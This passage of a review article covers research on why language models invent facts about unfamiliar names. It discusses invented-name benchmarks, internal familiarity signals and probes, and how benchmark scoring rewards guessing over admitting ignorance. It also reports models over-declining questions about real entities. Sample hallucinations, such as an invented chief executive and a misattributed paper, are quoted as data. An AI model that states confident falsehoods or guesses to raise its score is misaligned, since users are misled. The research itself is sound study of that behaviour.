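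A model has learned nothing about the invented star Bolo-03459, but the name still produces a vector, and the question makes clear that it is a star. The general rule can therefore produce something close to the vectors of constellations, which makes it easy for the model to give a familiar name. One model answered Scorpius. A general rule helps less with the invented firm Dalete Systems, because a chief executive's name depends much more on the particular firm. The model should therefore abstain more often, but one model still named a "Golan Vekstein" as the head of Dalete Systems.

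Models should therefore hallucinate more often on relations that are more linear. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction on the 15 relations in SyntHal and found a positive correlation in all four of their main models.

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.84 |

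The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only 15 points. No single relation accounts for the correlations, which remain at least 0.52 when any one relation is left out. Two larger models from the company Mistral also fit the pattern, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion weights and 0.58 at 123 billion.

Models also answered questions about real people, firms and stars correctly more often for more linear relations. Their wrong answers for these relations were more often of the right type, such as a real country when the answer should be a country. If the hypothesis is correct, the general rule that helps a model learn true facts also lets it produce believable false ones.

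None of this is causal evidence yet. Lu and colleagues fitted the maps to real pairs, but did not show that a model uses anything like them when it answers a question about an invented star. Showing that would require an intervention, such as altering the vectors inside the model while it answers and checking whether it then abstains.

Another possible explanation is that linear relations have fewer possible answers. For example, there are only 88 official constellations, and a model could guess a common one without any rule for getting from stars to constellations. To test this, Lu and colleagues estimated the effective number of answers to each question, a count that gives more weight to common answers. This number and the identity of the model together explained 61.4% of the variation in hallucination rates, after adjustment for the number of predictors. Adding linearity raised the figure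 to only 64.6%, and its effect was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). Linearity remained significant alongside the five other controls of this kind that they tried. With only 15 relations, the data can't clearly separate the two explanations.

SyntHal and PhantomBench also seem to disagree about which questions are risky. In PhantomBench, models invent answers more often for open-ended questions about meaning than for questions about dates, while SyntHal suggests that a small set of possible answers makes invention more likely. Both findings make sense if models invent more when they need less information to produce a plausible answer. A model can build a plausible definition from the parts of a term, or pick a plausible constellation from a short list of well-known names. It can't do either for an exact date or the name of an obscure firm's chief executive. This explanation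 goes beyond what either team tested, but it would be easy to check by asking the same models both kinds of question about the same names.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Jung and Gonen found that larger models, though they contain more knowledge, were not steadily better at detecting the gaps in it. The next table averages the rates from their study over the four basic kinds of question, giving equal weight to invented terms and invented entities such as events and festivals.

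| Model | Weights (billions) | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 21.7% |

In the Qwen family, the rate falls steadily up to 14 billion weights, then more than doubles at 32 billion. For questions about the location of invented events and other entities, it jumps from 16.1% to 43.1%. The larger Llama model also does much worse overall than the smaller one, but it does slightly better when asked whether a term exists (10.9% against 14.3%). When asked what a term means, its rate is nearly twice as high (50.9% against 26.4%). The larger model seems more likely to answer, but no worse at telling real terms from invented ones.

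That would not necessarily make it a worse model. Llama 3.1 8B has a low rate partly because it often declines questions, including many about real things. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on real entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave a correct account of the entity for 38.8% of questions. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. To judge whether the 70-billion-weight Llama distinguishes real from invented things better than the small one, we would also need the larger model's abstention rate on real things.

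Newer models are not reliably better either. By the same average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 23.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16.2% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger than 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 26.6%.

Reasoning models did badly on everything except existence questions. When asked whether invented terms existed, DeepSeek-R1 32B answered yes for only 9.4% of them, but when asked what the terms meant, it gave a meaning for 67.0%. For GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort, the figures were 4.1% and 54.8%. Training for reasoning may make models less likely to decline to answer, but this comparison can't establish that, because the reasoning models differ from the others in many other ways.

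The amount of reasoning does not appear to cause the hallucinations. GPT-OSS 20B's hallucination rate for meanings of terms fell from 54.8% at low effort to 41.0% at medium effort. About a fifth of the medium-effort replies ran out of space before reaching an answer, which could have hidden some hallucinations. But even if every unfinished reply had ended in one, the rate would have been 52.5%, still a little lower than at low effort.

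The same model can answer too readily on one test and decline too often on another, so a single hallucination rate describes its behavior poorly. *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-OSS 20B declined 55.9% of questions about real entities, one of the highest shares in the paper.

Companies and researchers also train specialist models on medical or legal text, partly to make them more reliable in those fields. Jung and Gonen tested three such models on invented terms from each model's field and compared each with a general model of the same family.

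| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

MedGemma hallucinated about half as often as its general-purpose counterpart, but still did so in almost half of its replies. The two specialist models derived from Mistral did worse than the general model. Learning a field's vocabulary evidently doesn't teach a model which terms don't exist in that field, and it may make an invented term seem more plausible. But with only three pairs of models, the differences could equally come from how each developer did the additional training.

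The hallucination rate doesn't count false details in replies that abstain. Jung and Gonen found such details in 17% of the abstaining replies they checked by hand. If that share held for a model with a hallucination rate of 10%, about 25% of all its replies would contain something false.

### Invented names and rare real ones

Few people ask about things that testers made up, but they do ask about rare diseases, minor court cases and little-known researchers, and models' answers to such questions are hard to check on a large scale. Tests with invented names would be much more useful if they showed how models behave on rare real ones, but the evidence on whether they do appears to conflict.

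Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can serve as a proxy for rare ones. They compared invented terms and entities with common ones and with rare ones, which appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus. They measured how often eight models abstained on four kinds of question about these items. Across the 64 combinations of model, question type and item group (terms or entities), the abstention rate for invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare items, but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

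The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare items. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstaining replies into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting that the name was a misspelling. They measured how much the mix of types differed between groups, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare items, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

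Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *HalluHard*. Their main benchmark consists of long conversations, but they also ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Of these, 200 compare invented items with real but obscure ones, which they call niche. There are 50 questions each about invented artworks, obscure real artworks, invented research papers and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The invented and niche items used the same question templates, which covered facts such as an artwork's medium or a paper's authors, year and DOI (the code that identifies a publication). The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, mix obscure and invented facts, so they can't be used for this comparison.

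Models tended to abstain on the invented artworks and papers but hallucinate about the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item usually has no consistent trace in the training text, while a niche one has left a few traces. They call the niche case a "dangerous middle zone", where the model has enough information to make a guess worthwhile but too little to get it right. In the tennis example, Konstantinos Akratopoulos would be a greater risk than Lukas Wenderhalm.

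Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams measured different things. A correlation shows whether two rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 80% and 70% of invented items but on 50%, 40% and 30% of rare real ones. The correlation is 1, yet every model is far more likely to answer about the rare real items. Jung and Gonen's result is therefore compatible with a large gap like the one Fan and colleagues describe.

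The definitions of rarity differ as well. A model with 8 billion weights may have learned nothing usable about something that appears at most 15 times in Dolma, in which case it can't distinguish it from something invented. Most of Jung and Gonen's eight models are about that size. Fan and colleagues tested frontier models, which are much larger and have probably retained more. A paper with 40 citations also has its title and authors in at least 40 reference lists, so a frontier model may well recognise the title. Fan and colleagues themselves point out that what counts as niche depends on a model's training data.

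The questions also call for different kinds of facts. A model could know a paper's subject, authors and journal and still be unable to reproduce its DOI, which is close to an arbitrary string. Questions like this expose models that recognise an item but lack the detail. Jung and Gonen mostly asked for looser facts. They recorded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers about rare items were right, and answering may be correct when the item is real.

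The effect of reasoning in Fan and colleagues' experiment also depended on the model. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The contrast between PhantomBench's reasoning models and its other models may therefore be due more to the particular models tested than to reasoning.

For now, invented names seem a fair way to rank models by how they respond to names they don't recognise, but a poor way to estimate how often a model will be wrong about rare things. They probably lead to underestimates when a model recognises a name but knows little else about it. Settling this would require asking both small and frontier models the same questions about invented, rare and common items, and marking the answers about real items as right or wrong.

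## How a model registers internally that a name is familiar

Jung and Gonen found that models often explain invented terms even though, when asked directly, they express doubt that the terms exist. A model may therefore contain information that a name is unfamiliar without using it in its reply. Researchers look for this information by measuring the model's internal activity, and they test the information's effects by altering that activity while the model answers.

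A model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, which a stack of layers adds to in turn. Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a question can contain information about a name near the beginning. Many properties correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and the further a vector extends in a direction, the more strongly that property is present. A familiarity signal is a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates names it saw often in training from names it saw rarely or never.

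### A default refusal and what switches it off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so they built a replacement model with 30 million features, many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features raised or lowered one another's activity as the model produced the next word. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activity of groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

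They compared two questions, one about which sport Michael Jordan plays and one about Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about. Claude answered "Basketball" to the first, and to the second it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. But when the team had the model simply continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a chat, it wrote that he plays pickleball. The graphs suggest how the chat version avoids such guesses:

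1. Features that respond to the chat format itself activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology. This happens for any question, so the model declines by default.
2. The parts of the name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the person, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
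4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

With Batkin, the third step doesn't happen. Features related to sport still push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. On this account, a model can decline to answer a question about Lukas Wenderhalm because nothing about him is familiar, without detecting that he is invented.

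The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. When the team turned up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question made Claude decline, and turning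 them up in the Batson question made it invent a paper.

Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and treated that recognition as knowledge of the answer. The same mechanism could explain why Fan and colleagues found obscure real papers and artworks more dangerous than invented ones. The names of the real works may be just familiar enough to switch off the default refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The replacement model only approximates Claude, and it takes the behaviour of the attention heads as given without explaining it. Contrary to the simple picture, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. In general, the team had to change features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting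 effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related signals in open models, using many more names. They worked mainly with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If **x** is the vector, it calculates

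**a** = JumpReLU(**x***W*₁ + **b**₁) and **x̂** = **a***W*₂ + **b**₂.

The numbers in **a** are called latents. JumpReLU sets every latent below a threshold to zero, so only a few stay active. Each row of *W*₂ is a direction, and **x̂** adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strength. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where the first term penalises a poor copy of **x** and the second penalises using many latents. Because so few are active at once, a latent often corresponds to one recognisable concept.

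To find latents for familiarity, the team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The team discarded the rest. They then scored each latent by how often it was active on the last token of a name:

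*s* = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

A high score marks a latent for known names, and a strongly negative score marks one for unknown names. To find general latents, the team judged each by its worst result across the four kinds of name. The best ones were in the middle layers. One "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one "unknown" latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The team also tested 283 songs released after the models' training. As expected for songs the models had never read about, the "unknown" latents were active more often and the "known" latents less often.

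The team then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma by adding a multiple of a latent's direction **d** to the vector:

**x** → **x** + α**d**.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model declined without steering to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with steering it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer write to the "unknown" direction also made it decline far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

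Steering also affected how the models recalled facts. When a model completes a sentence about a film, certain attention heads in the later layers copy the film's attributes from its name to the end of the sentence, where the answer forms. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore supply less information to the answer, leaving the model to rely on what is typical of films or players in general.

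The autoencoders were trained on activations from Gemma's base model, the version trained only to continue text, but their directions also steered the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues took this as evidence that chat training reuses an existing signal. Claude's guess of pickleball outside the chat format would fit this, since a base model can register that a name is unfamiliar but hasn't been trained to decline.

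### Whether models rely on these directions

The steering added a vector about twice as long as the model's own vector at that point, which may produce a state that no ordinary question would. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether Ferrando and colleagues' latents also matter at the values they take naturally.

They paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. They then copied a latent's value from the unknown question into the known one and measured how much more often the model declined. If *Y* is the abstention rate, the strength of the effect is

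ρ = [*Y*(known, with copied value) − *Y*(known)] / [*Y*(unknown) − *Y*(known)].

Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the value raised the 10% rate to 60%, ρ would be 1 and the latent would account for the whole difference. If the rate rose only to 15%, ρ would be 0.1.

Che and Li confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown names and that strong steering with the "unknown" latent changes how often the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declines. But at natural values, either latent transferred only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown names. In another test, they referred to a known entity by a rare alias, which made the model less accurate. Copying in the value of the "known" latent from the common name did not restore the lost accuracy. A direction for refusing instructions had clear effects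 at natural values, which shows that the method can detect an effect.

Familiarity may still play a part in declining, because several parts of a model may carry the same information, and changing one of them would then have little effect. Che and Li also tried a simpler direction, the average vector for unknown names minus the average for known names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into questions about known names had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown names had a weak one. In Gemma, removal worked better than copying. According to Che and Li, Galeone and colleagues found that detecting invented names and steering refusals can involve separate directions, while Vicentino found that removing several such features from a Qwen model made it hallucinate more.

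There is good evidence that these latents track familiarity and that strong interventions on them change behaviour, but the evidence that they cause a model to decline to answer in ordinary use is much weaker. The same doubt applies to the Claude circuit, because the interventions on it were also unusually strong.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish models

A familiarity signal can be present even in models that almost never decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four models from the Polish Bielik family, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones that looked Polish, like "Roman Lewandowicz". The models had to say in one sentence who or what each was, and Brzezinka recorded their internal activity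 at the last token of the question, before any answer began.

One way to read the signal was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors. Another required no training and measured how widely activity spreads across the neurons of a layer. If *aᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i*, its share is *pᵢ* = *aᵢ*² / Σ*aⱼ*², and the two measures are

IPR = Σ *pᵢ*² and *S* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

If *n* neurons shared the activity equally, IPR would be 1/*n* and *S* would be log *n*, so a single active neuron would give an IPR of 1 and an *S* of 0. Brzezinka thought recalling a fact might concentrate activity in fewer neurons than making one up.

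In every domain and model, the better of these two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. The next table gives the results for athletes, using the better spread measure. Its last two columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes had all five sampled answers marked correct. Any error made an answer incorrect under strict marking, while under lenient marking it mainly had to get the person's identity and sport right and contain no invented major achievements.

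| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model separates famous athletes from the others about as well as the largest does, but it produces very few correct facts about them. Models seem to learn which names are common long before they learn reliable facts about the people.

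The signal hardly ever appeared in the replies. Four models each answered five times about each of 126 athletes, and another language model that audited the 2,520 answers found two refusals and one hedge. The rest were direct assertions, including those about athletes who do not exist. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged the models from declining, but it doesn't prevent a model from doing so. Google's Gemma 4 12B got the same questions and declined all five times for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the two model families.

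### Unusual spelling and small samples

Invented names are also unusual strings of letters, so a probe that separates them from famous names might be detecting odd spelling rather than a lack of knowledge. The number of tokens in a name alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model splits words into tokens.

Comparing famous names with obscure ones avoids this problem because all of them are real, and the separation was just as good. But if the signal reflected only familiarity, obscure and invented athletes should look alike, and the table shows that they differ slightly. Some of that difference may come from spelling, and some from the model's slight familiarity with the real names.

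Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), tested the spelling explanation with 1,200 real Polish entities and 240 invented ones of similar length in tokens. The real entities ranged from famous to obscure, measured by Wikipedia page views. A classifier that saw only the letters separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786, while probes on four models reached 0.859 to 0.934. Spelling can therefore explain much of the separation, but apparently not all of it.

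The strongest evidence that spelling doesn't explain the probe's score comes from comparing two general models with versions of them trained further on Polish text. Among real names, the correlation between the probe's score and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The names and the way the models split them into tokens stayed the same, so the change must come from the added training text. In Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, which had not been adapted to Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11. Their probes separated real names from invented ones, but the scores were only weakly related to how famous the real ones were.

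Each comparison in the first study also had only 84 names, while the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can easily find accidental patterns. Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates the score further. To measure this, Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, thousands of times. The best score exceeded roughly 0.70 to 0.74 in one run out of twenty. A score near 0.7 is therefore weak evidence in a study of this size, and the smallest model's 0.70 for telling obscure athletes from invented ones could be chance. Chance cannot explain the scores above 0.9, which also held up when half of the names were used to choose the layer and the other half to test it, at 0.93 to 0.97 for the spread measures.

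### Familiar names that do not exist

A familiarity signal reflects how much a model has read about something, and people write a great deal about things that don't exist. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models statements about real places, medicines and words, about famous fictional ones such as the cartoon city Bikini Bottom, and about newly invented ones such as "Norminsk". They estimated familiarity from the probability each model gave to each statement's final words. On average, statements about real things ranked as most familiar, followed by those about famous fictions and then those about newly invented things.

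A name can look familiar to a model even if the thing it names is invented. Bikini Bottom and Norminsk are both invented places, but only Bikini Bottom appears on many web pages. A fake disease that researchers had described online would presumably look familiar for the same reason, while a real village with almost no written record looks much like an invented one. The signal can suggest that a model has read little about Akratopoulos or Wenderhalm, but it can't show that only one of them existed. This matters little for the reply, because the model should admit ignorance in both cases.

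### Why familiarity predicts correct answers poorly

Brzezinka also tried to separate the famous athletes the Bielik models described correctly from those they got wrong. The results were inconsistent. In the largest model, one probe reached 0.93, but the error group had only nine athletes. Other probes did no better than with shuffled labels. A familiarity signal can show that the name Roman Lewandowicz is unfamiliar to a model, but it can't show that the model is about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

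In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements, then divided the wrong answers into two groups. They blocked the attention heads from passing information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that the model had drawn on something it had learned about the subject. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city closely linked to him. If the predictions changed less, they called the error "unassociated". An example is naming Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, someone the model had learned nothing about.

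Methods that use Llama's internal activity to detect hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors, which is close to chance at the lower end. The activity behind "Chicago" looked very similar to the activity behind a correct answer, because in both cases the model was recalling something about the subject. After being trained to refuse, the model refused 82% of the prompts that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

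Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so roughly three in ten errors about these subjects were the kind that a familiarity signal tends to miss. Claude's mistake about Karpathy may be similar, since Claude named a real paper from the field he is known for.

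### Whether the model knows what a probe can read

When a probe separates familiar from unfamiliar names, the model's activity contains information about which names are familiar. But researchers supplied the labels, and the probe's classifier does the separating. The model itself may not use the information, so the probe's success is not enough to show that the model can tell which names it knows.

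A probe may also respond to claims that look dubious in general, rather than to the model's own ignorance. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented details in long answers. Probes trained on one model could also detect inventions in text that other models had written, which makes them more useful but suggests that they partly detect such claims. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem, because their confidence scores mostly tracked how hard a question is for everybody. The comparison of models before and after training on Polish is better evidence of a link between a model's internal signals and what that model has learned.

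Models show little sign of being able to report the signal when asked directly. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted these answers only slightly in the expected direction.

Brzezinka's follow-up, which steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction at one layer, gives stronger evidence that the signal can affect replies. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then made up fluent biographies. Steering by the same amount in random directions only produced garbled text. The familiarity direction was almost at right angles to a refusal direction in a later layer, which fits the idea that recognising a name and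 declining to answer are separate steps.

Even so, this experiment doesn't show that Gemma normally uses this direction to decide whether to decline. As Brzezinka acknowledges, the intervention continued throughout the answer, and the same names were used to find the direction and to test it. Gemma's refusals also depended on the topic. It declined between 52% and 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. Such a signal alone can't establish whether a model that answers despite it is dishonest.

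### A check before answering

The signal is available before a model writes its first word and takes almost no compute to read. A developer could use it to decide whether the model should answer from memory, search or decline. Brzezinka tested this idea on 320 entities per model, most of them real. The probe ranked the entities from most to least familiar, and an outside model judged the answers. The next table shows the error rate averaged over every possible cutoff, from answering only about the most familiar names to answering about all of them. The last column shows the results of ranking the entities by how much five sampled answers differ in meaning, a method called semantic entropy.

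| Model | No check | Familiarity probe | Five answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| PLLuM 12B | 92% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 98% | 92% | 94% |

The probe helps about as much as comparing five answers, and it works before the model has written any. Even with the check, most answers were wrong, because the models had learned very little about most of these names. The figures for Gemma are hard to compare because the judge counted most of its refusals as correct.

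Such a check would have to work even when the wording of the question changes. In the first Bielik study, questions about cities began with "What is" and questions about people began with "Who is". In one model, a probe trained on cities separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.64. When the questions about cities and writers shared the same wording, probes trained on cities reached 0.82 to 0.98 on writers. If a model declined to answer whenever the score was low, it would also withhold correct answers about obscure people and places more often than about famous ones, so it may be better to have the model search instead.

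A check on the question can't catch an invented detail in an answer about something familiar, such as a fake court case in a reply about a well-known area of law. Obeso and colleagues' probes address this by scoring every token as the model writes it. To train them, the team had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which names, dates and citations in long answers had support. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected unsupported details with an AUROC of 0.87. Adding small trainable components inside the model raised this to 0.90, while a version of semantic entropy reached 0.71. A proof of concept also showed that a system could stop and abstain when the score rises.

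The exact scores are uncertain because these labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the team planted known errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling identified 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct details.

The 70-billion-weight Llama is much larger than the open models in the 2026 experiments by Che and Li and by Brzezinka, which have at most 14 billion weights. Little is publicly known about how well these signals work in today's strongest models, because reading a familiarity signal requires access to a model's internal activity, and for closed models only the developer has it.

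## How training decides whether a model guesses or declines

The Bielik models and Gemma 4 both detected unfamiliar names, but only Gemma often declined to answer, probably because their developers trained them differently. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then rewarding the replies that people or automatic checks prefer. Pretraining produces a tendency to guess, which post-training can weaken or strengthen.

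### Why predicting text leads to guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements on some subject and *E* the set of plausible errors. Someone mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts and uses the language model to sort them, labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If err_sort is the share of wrong labels and err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, then

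err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of real text above it, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the labels are no more accurate than coin flips, err_sort is 0.5, and nearly everything the model writes on the subject is false.

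Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

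It may seem odd that facts seen once should matter, since a model could memorise them. They matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet plenty of new ones, and Alan Turing devised an estimate based on this idea. If *s* is the share of facts seen once among *N* training examples, the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

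err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With *s* = 0.20, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms take off 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 points, and the bound gives no information.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of this result that did not cover questions or replies of "I don't know". The newer version covers both and implies that adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not remove the problem.

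The bound applies to a well-calibrated predictor of text, and an assistant doesn't have to be one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Claude 3.5 Haiku partly follows this approach, since it declines to answer by default in the chat format.

The theory also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. The titles of books and papers usually appear many times, on publishers' pages and in reference lists, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such titles poorly. The theorem also treats every wrong answer as equally plausible, whereas a name like Wenderhalm makes Graz a better guess than Osaka. It sets a minimum error rate for a pretrained model but can't predict which questions draw the most invented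 answers.

### When guessing pays

Post-training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because most of the tests on which developers compete reward it.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, the expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for declining, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A random guess is right one time in 365, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

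A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, answering has an expected score of

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The next table shows how the penalty affects a likely answer and an unlikely one.

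| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score if 80% likely to be right | Expected score if 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −7.0 |

Giving *t* points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because rescaling one set of scores and adding a constant gives the other.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that answer lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

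In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always guess.

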